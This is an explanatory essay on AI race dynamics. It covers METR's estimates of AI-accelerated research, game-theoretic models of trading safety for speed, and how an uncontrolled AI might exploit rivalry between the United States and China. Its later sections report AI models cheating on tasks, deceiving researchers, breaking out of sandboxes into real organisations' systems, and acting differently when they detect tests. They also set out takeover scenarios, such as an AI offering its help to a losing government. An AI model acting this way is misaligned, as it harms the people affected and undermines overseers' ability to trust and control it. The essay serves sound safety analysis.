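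A newer reason to expect wider leads is that AI now does part of the research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI with 80 per cent of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

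Anthropic's numbers are similar. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July.

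The estimate is quite uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. The 1.4 figure might mean that other labs have sped up less, which would widen Anthropic's lead, but METR suggests other explanations, including that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

Much of the evidence is also secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". The leaders know that followers learn from them, and they can make that learning harder by withholding information.

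A lasting speed advantage would widen the leader's lead. If a follower is three months behind and the leader doubles its pace while the follower doesn't, then after a year the leader will have made 24 months of progress at the old rate and the follower 12. The follower will then be where the leader was seven and a half months earlier, so the lag will have more than doubled.

So far nothing like this has happened among released models. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is also about three months. The measures differ, so small changes mean little, but the best followers must have sped up as well. One likely reason is that they have their own AI assistants and can often rent the leaders' models. This would change if the leaders kept their best research models to themselves. The gap in ability can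 also grow while the lag in months stays steady, because three months of progress adds twice as much when progress is twice as fast.

### Can AI do the research that matters?

If AI could already invent new training methods, the labs with the best models and the most chips could pull away quickly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by Epoch AI. Researchers had recently published a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch asked AI models that had never seen this technique to find a method that worked as well. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models also overstated their results.

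That evidence covers only one technique and does not include the newest models, but METR's own tests support the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. Yet when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

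These results are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic. A lab can move much faster when AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people choose the ideas. But if researchers spend half their time on things other than coding, even instant coding can only double the pace, a limit raised in the discussion of METR researcher Kwa's analysis of what Anthropic's extra code is worth.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether this speed-up could lead to further speed-ups. He thinks a doubling without obvious problems from limited compute rules out the strongest claims that compute will hold research back. Compute could still hold research back later, and some new methods may only work at larger scale. Both possibilities would favour the labs with the most chips. If compute turned out not to matter much, good AI researchers would be enough, and a small lab with a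 strong model would have a better chance of overtaking the leaders.

### What a small lab would need to be decisive

A lab with a twentieth of a leader's compute would need a method more than twenty times as efficient to pull ahead. The leaders could probably copy the method within months, so the lab would have only that long to turn it into an advantage they could not undo. The most plausible way would be to use the method to speed up its own research so much that its lead grew faster than rivals could copy its work. This would require unusual secrecy and enough chips to exploit the method.

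A small lab could try to buy time by renting more compute, but the main suppliers are Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which have their own AI projects or investments to protect. Its government could also step in. Washington showed in June 2026 that it could cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models within days, and a lab about to dominate everyone else would attract far more attention than those models did. The government might then use the lab to gain a decisive advantage for itself.

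Open-weight developers face a further obstacle because the leaders can download their models, study them and run them on more chips. Developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek can take customers from the leaders and make it harder for the leaders to keep prices high, but they would have to stop releasing the weights of their best models before they could gain a decisive lead.

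## How racing trades safety for speed

A lab that is behind can try to catch up by skipping safety work, and a leader that expects this has a reason to skip some too. If this produces an AI that nobody can control, neither lab wins, and the damage may reach people who had no part in the race.

### The founding model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the tradeoff between safety and speed, and many later models build on it. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

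Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − D. Winning that way is worth almost s − D to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore stands aside as long as

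(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which means s ≤ D/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety of just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of just under 0.3 rather than the 0.25 it would get by standing aside. Both teams would be better off if both were fully safe, since the leader would get 1 instead of 0.4 and the runner-up 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the runner-up can't credibly promise to stay behind a fully safe leader, because it could overtake with a safety of just under 0.8 and get just under 0.8 instead of 0.5.

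| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A bystander has no say in how much safety the rivals trade for speed. A close race between two hostile rivals is also the worst case for the bystander if the disaster is large enough to reach it.

### More teams and more information

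Adding a team usually makes the race closer. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, the average lead of the best team over the second best is µ/3 with two teams and µ/4 with three. As long as µ is no larger than e, the average chance of disaster with n teams is

1 − µ/[e(n + 1)]

With µ at 0.3 and e at 0.5, a third team raises it from 80 to 85 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1.

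| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the values assumed. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak, which becomes rare as the range of capabilities widens. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, however capable both are. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, two teams face a 42 per cent chance of disaster if capabilities are public and 33 per cent if each team knows only its own.

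Extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and the range of capabilities is wide, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 4, adding a third team lowers the risk from 4.7 to 3.1 per cent.

When capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams affects safety. A bystander lab therefore doesn't affect safety while it stays in third place, however close it gets. If it overtakes the runner-up but not the leader, it makes the race more dangerous by shrinking the leader's margin.

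### How much a small lead is worth

Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place in Epoch AI's index in October 2026. Taken literally, the founding model implies that tied labs take no precautions, but Anthropic has given the public only a more limited version of its Mythos model.

Luck may be part of the explanation. In the founding model the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead let the chance of winning rise smoothly with the gap in scores. How steeply it rises depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness. When m is 6, a team whose score is 0.2 higher after the deduction for safety wins 77 per cent of the time, and when m is 20, it wins 98 per cent of the time.

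In this model, two evenly matched rivals each choose a safety of 2/(em), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity (e) of 0.5, safety is 0.67 when m is 6 and 0.2 when m is 20. A lower m means that research depends more on luck, so a racer gains less by cutting corners. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the D/e of the original model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. Early estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries published important results on fission. Once the estimates had narrowed, the United States spent heavily on the Manhattan Project. It went ahead with its first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown was very unlikely. The war would have encouraged secrecy and haste anyway,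 so the case only weakly supports the theory.

They also find that public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge, and is more dangerous only when decisiveness is high. One reason is that rivals who have to guess may overestimate each other. Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles in the late 1950s, and the US Air Force expected them to have hundreds by 1959. By 1961 the United States had built 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

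### When only the careless pay

The founding model treats a disaster as equally bad for all the racers. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead starts by assuming that a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. Its model is evolutionary, meaning players copy whichever strategies have done best. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

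An unsafe player moves s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. (Here s stands for speed.) When the final prize matters much more than earnings along the way, a group of unsafe players earns s(1 − p) times as much per round as a group of safe ones. The players as a group are therefore better off safe if

p > 1 − 1/s

But safety spreads by imitation only under a stricter condition. Suppose a player meets one safe opponent and one unsafe one. A safe player gets half the prize from the first race and nothing from the second. An unsafe player gets the whole prize from the first and half from the second, multiplied by s(1 − p). Safety pays better only if 0.5 is more than 1.5 × s(1 − p), which means

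p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe players are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the two risk thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, players do better by taking risks, and Han and colleagues warn that rules against doing so could do harm. Between the thresholds, the players would all be better off acting safely but end up acting unsafely. Above 78 per cent, they choose safety without regulation. In very long races, where earnings along the way matter more than the prize, safe strategies prevail at lower levels of risk.

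The results reportedly still hold when the racers share the damage. But the measure of welfare leaves out everyone who isn't racing, which could make a one-in-three chance of disaster look acceptable.

A setback that mostly hurts the developer responsible, such as a failed product or a leak of customers' data, can also help a careful competitor. If two reckless racers each have an independent 60 per cent chance of failing, both fail 36 per cent of the time, and a slower third party could then win. But an AI that escapes human control could harm the third party too.

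### Newer models with different conclusions

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about very dangerous technologies. Two firms choose how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

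The outcome depends on how dangerous it would be to race forever, which they express as a single hazard rate h:

- If h < (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind they study keeps them permanently at the pace of safety research.
- If h lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If h > (1 − g)α, holding back is an equilibrium and racing at full speed forever isn't.

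With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms hold back at much lower levels of danger.

A moderate danger can do more harm than a severe one, because it isn't frightening enough to make firms stop racing. This depends on the firms judging the danger correctly. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its newest models for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. That is a concern in AI, where the leading labs have unreleased models.

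Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that even more openness could help. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace that is best for all of them together. This doesn't contradict the findings of Armstrong and colleagues, who studied what happens when labs know one another's position but keep their methods to themselves. But real labs publish late and selectively. Gan estimates that three racing labs would go from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. That estimate is only illustrative, because the 18 months is an assumption taken from a scenario.

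*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is closer to the founding model. It finds that when more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share of them on speed and less on safety, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do more harm than good. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

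Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. By this account, funding an additional lab is a risky way to reduce the leaders' power.

### What people do when they play

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people race in pairs and analysed data from 338 participants. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

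The experimenters had expected fewer unsafe choices at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either, but their opponent's last move did. Players were more likely to be unsafe after their opponent had been. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though this result only just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. The experimenters looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Even so, the results cast some doubt on the idea that greater danger will restrain racers.

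*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the same game with AI language models as the players. Their strategies were more extreme than people's.

Intelligence Rising is a much richer simulation. Players form four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and one large technology company from each country. Each turn, they choose policies and decide what AI research to fund. They try to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarizes 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

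Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but as the end of a game approached, they often ignored it until the last moment or tried to get someone else to pay for it. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Several teams often reached the goal on the same turn, and a single unsafe system was enough to spoil the outcome for everyone.

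In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Unlike spending on AI, such an attack could exhaust both rivals, but nothing in the game suggests that an outsider would profit. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that in early versions, teams that neither did advanced AI research nor governed it had few options and rarely affected the result. Later versions left such teams out and treated start-ups only as occasional shocks, though Anthropic began as a start-up. The games therefore can't test whether a bystander could win.

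The games are better evidence of how a race could go wrong than of how often it would. Some of what the facilitators observed was built into the rules. They designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they decided the results of many of the players' moves. The three facilitators also helped write the paper, and they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, and many worked in AI or were training to. A player who takes a risk near the end of an afternoon's game also has far less to lose than a company director.

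### Does safety always cost speed?

In the founding model, every unit of safety costs a unit of capability. Suppose instead that it costs k units, so a team's score is c − ks. By the same reasoning as before, the leader can then afford a safety of

D/(ke)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, halving k, the speed lost for each unit of safety, raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. If k is 0.4 or less, the leader can be completely safe. The model's gloomy results depend heavily on k, which nobody has measured.

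There are good reasons to think k is sometimes low or even negative. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* pointed out that an AI has to be safe in some respects to be effective in the real world. Training on human feedback, which grew partly out of safety research, also made language models much more useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

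In other industries, safety can help a company sell its products. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites drug makers, which must prove that their products are safe before selling them and face lawsuits if they aren't. Doctors and patients also prefer medicines with a good safety record. AI has little comparable regulation or liability so far, and customers find it hard to judge how safe a model is.

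The assumed trade-off between safety and speed looks weak for everyday reliability and much stronger for the disasters that the model is about, largely because of what customers can see. A business notices when an AI invents facts or deletes its files, so a developer that prevents this gains sales. The business is much less likely to notice whether the developer spent three months checking for rare failures or hidden goals. This work delays a release and earns little, but it is the most relevant to losing control of an AI.

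Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that the advantage of going first can lead competing firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experience. A latecomer can therefore gain from the racers' mistakes, as long as those mistakes are survivable.

### What a leader does with a large lead

In the founding model, the winner gains nothing by finishing sooner, so the leader uses its whole lead for safety. A real company or government may want to finish sooner to earn money earlier, extend its lead or guard against a rival it can't see. A leader with a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5 could be completely safe. If it used half of that lead for speed, the chance of disaster would be 50 per cent.

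Some theory and history suggest that a lead does not always make a racer slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that is already far ahead of safety research keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for that research to catch up. The United States was still at war with Japan when it tested its atomic bomb in July 1945, but Germany, the rival it had feared, had surrendered two months earlier. After learning in 1961 that it had ten times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, the United States built more than a thousand by 1965.

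A large lead can also make the follower more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states use a new technology before they know how to control its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind holds back unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of this work, report that a wider gap increases the danger when the rivals are very hostile and reduces it when they aren't. If AI research starts to speed itself up and the leaders pull away, the race may become more dangerous between states that can't accept second place, but safer among companies that can.

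## How an uncontrolled AI system could gain from human rivalry

Two rivals racing to build an AI system can both lose to it, even if they watch each other closely. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China would carry three risks: a country could lose to its rival, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of the AI.

At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. Rendall and colleagues think that only Washington is promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke a contest with China and then come second.

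War becomes more likely because nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles. Each government may think it is ahead, or one may attack because it fears the other is about to gain an unbeatable lead. Nuclear weapons are a strong reason not to attack, and officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it. But their disbelief could also make them slow to notice an AI getting out of control.

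The risk of losing control comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI pursue what its developers intend. Developers train a system by rewarding its behaviour, but many different goals could produce the same behaviour, so they often can't tell which one the system has. A system with the wrong goal could be dangerous without being conscious or hostile, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system has more resources and isn't switched off. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

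A developer with no rivals could also lose control of its AI, so the counterfactual test applies here too. If AI systems are easy to control, a race makes little difference. If nobody can control them, a race mainly makes the disaster happen sooner. A race matters most if control is possible but takes more time or care than the racers allow.

### What rivalry could give an AI system

Formal race models explain why rivals cut back on safety work, but they don't account for testing getting harder as AI improves. Recent AI models can often tell when they are being tested, and some behave differently when they can. Developers therefore need longer and more realistic tests just when competition leaves less time for them. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, released two more models later that month and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels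 GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. A schedule like that leaves just weeks to find a flaw that may appear only in rare conditions.

Racers may also give AI systems more authority because people are too slow. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, and Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this doesn't bind the other nuclear powers.

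In an AI lab, the pressure comes from research speed. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research at two rival labs, and one of them stops using its AI for six months to investigate a warning sign. In that time it makes as much progress as its rival makes in three months, so it falls three months behind. That is about the current gap between the best open and closed models, and a lab that expects to fall that far behind has a reason to explain the warning away.

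A dangerous system might have copies in several countries, so stopping it could require rivals to act together. Each might suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to slow it down, and might hesitate to share evidence that could reveal how its own models work. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, writes that OpenAI seems to have waited many months before disclosing that its AI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages.

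Competitors sometimes learn from each other's warnings. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and found three similar incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. But the two companies are in the same country and under the same laws, and cooperation between Washington and Beijing would be much harder.

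An AI could exploit a rivalry most directly by offering to help the losing side. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggested in 2016 that an AI could send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", and promise to help them dominate the world.

Suppose a government values victory at 100, defeat at 20 and a disaster at 0, and has a 10 per cent chance of winning alone. Its prospects are then worth

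0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28

Suppose a government values victory at 100, defeat by its rival at 20 and disaster at 0, and has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Its prospects are then worth 28. If an AI can guarantee victory but might betray the government and cause a disaster, the government should accept its help whenever it thinks the chance of betrayal is below 72 per cent. If the rivals were less hostile and the government valued defeat at 80, its prospects would be worth 82, and it should accept only if it thought the chance of betrayal was below 18 per cent. A government with an 80 per cent chance of winning should also be cautious, even if it hates its rival, because its prospects are already worth 84.

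This resembles Simmel's case of rivals bidding for a third party's support, except that here the third party makes the offer. The example assumes that the government could use what it received. A country with few advanced chips might not be able to run the system, and many of the governments with the least to lose are in that position.

### Small forces among divided enemies

Small Spanish and Portuguese forces exploited other people's quarrels in their sixteenth-century conquests. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses these conquests to argue that an AI wouldn't need to be more powerful than everyone else combined before it could take over the world.

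Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. The Aztecs had many enemies, above all the city-state of Tlaxcala, and tens of thousands of local soldiers joined the Spanish siege of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532, just after Atahualpa had won a civil war against his half-brother. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, partly by exploiting quarrels among local rulers.

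Historians give other causes too. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a textbook chapter, says that smallpox killed thousands of people in Tenochtitlan and contributed as much to the Spanish victory as arms and strategy did. In Peru, disease is hard to separate from rivalry, because the civil war followed the death of the previous ruler, possibly from smallpox. Kokotajlo replied to critics that disease played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso mostly conquered trading ports, a much smaller achievement than bringing down an empire.

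Most of the soldiers who defeated the Aztec Empire were Cortés's local allies, who had their own reasons for fighting, so it is misleading to credit the victory to his 600 men. The Spanish were the smallest group in the coalition, but Spain afterwards asserted its authority over the peoples who had helped it. The Tlaxcalans kept some privileges under Spanish rule but lost their independence. A government that accepted an AI's help against a rival could lose its independence to the AI in the same way.

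Famous conquests are also a biased sample. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men, and only four of those who marched inland reached Mexico. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he was no historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read some history books and hadn't changed his mind. The cases show that a small group can sometimes beat divided opponents without overwhelming strength, but they don't show how often this happens.

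### Whether a racer's own product is a bystander

Unlike the conquistadors, who came from outside with their own weapons and a kingdom that could send more, an AI system would start inside one of the racers, on that racer's chips and under its control. It is a bystander only in that it is not one of the two rivals.

A ruler's own guard is a closer comparison. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, al-Salih Ayyub, bought large numbers of enslaved soldiers, known as mamluks, partly because he was competing for power with his relatives in Syria. He armed, trained and paid them. He died in 1249, while Egypt was fighting a French crusade. The following year the mamluks killed his heir and took power, and they ruled Egypt until 1517.

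An AI system would likewise need no resources of its own, because its developers would provide chips, electricity and access to their computers, and a race makes them provide more of each. The weakest player in a truel (a three-way duel) benefits because both opponents ignore it. AI developers, however, pay close attention to their systems and compete to make them stronger.

Unlike Aztec rulers or Egyptian sultans, developers can also run a system thousands of times in simulated situations, study its internal workings, retrain it and cut off its electricity. But an AI can copy itself, which no soldier can do.

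An AI system that copied itself to a rented server would gain something, but the gain would be decisive only if the system could survive a joint effort by the United States and China to shut it down. A superintelligence might survive such an effort. A weaker system would have a better chance if the two countries distrusted each other too much to cooperate, so human rivalry probably matters most for systems that are more capable than today's but still far from superintelligent.

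### How current systems misbehave

One sign that developers don't fully control their systems is reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the work. Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some results in the table come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI and Anthropic's AI agents cheat far less than competitors").

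| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading labs, took the top seven places. If a close race made the leaders neglect safety, one would expect the opposite. However, reliable agents also sell better, so these companies had a commercial reason to fix the problem anyway. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, which fits the idea that followers take more risks. But Google's results range from 8 to 63 per cent, so a developer's position in the race can't fully explain the results.

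Cheating on an ordinary task does little harm in itself, but Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that such cheating is a warning about behaviour when more is at stake. Some experimental evidence supports this. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

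AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. AISI found that more capable models weren't more likely to cheat, and its researchers blamed training methods instead, according to the security news site CyberScoop. Even if the rate stayed the same, the problem could grow as agents take on more tasks. An agent that cheats 0.8 per cent of the time would cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks.

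The security incidents of summer 2026 were more serious. Anthropic eventually found four cases in which its models had accessed real organisations' systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. In a separate British test, one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had switched off the model's usual safeguards against hacking.

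Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) blames poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Moody objects that calling such agents "rogue" misleadingly treats them as people. He has a point, because nothing in Anthropic's explanation suggests that the models were trying to seize power. But a system can be uncontrolled without seeking power, and these models did things nobody had authorised, though people could still shut them down.

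How common such behaviour is remains hard to say. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records, which found the same four cases and no others as serious. That is one in 120 million, compared with about one in five in the British test. The rates probably differ mainly because the AI systems in the searched records had fewer opportunities for such behaviour. The first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access and flagged only 9.2 million records, many of them unrelated to hacking. The low average rate is therefore not very reassuring if racers keep giving AI systems more access.

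### Models that companies held back

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar relays reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, so it had commercial value.

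This is good evidence that a company in a close race will sometimes give up a release for safety. But OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 Astra, and by mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The decision delayed an upgrade by only a few weeks, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if a safety problem threatened to put it a year behind.

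A company that holds back a model's release may still let its own staff use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats the company's internal use of AI as a more likely source of catastrophe than use by customers. A lab that withheld a model from customers but still used it for research would run much of the risk, and a close race gives it a reason to keep using the model.

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour as low. It raised the rating from "very low" in September because of the summer's incidents, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic also rated the risk from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low when it released the model in November, and that the new model was less prone to breaking out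 of sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which companies test AI.

That is an improvement in the kind of behaviour that had caused the incidents. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and outside checks have been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the August report, relatively lightweight. They had only the report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

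Good test results may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the previous version's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This quick experiment used a single artificial task, so it can't show how large the effect is in general. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that awareness of being tested seemed to influence what Mythos 5.2 did in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit records. Anthropic said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

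Developers have caught serious faults in today's systems, fixed some of them and kept the ability to shut models down. This is fairly reassuring about current systems but much weaker evidence about later ones. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A system that could reliably hide harmful goals would do as well on those tests as a safe one.

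### Could alignment, rival AIs or better defences prevent it?

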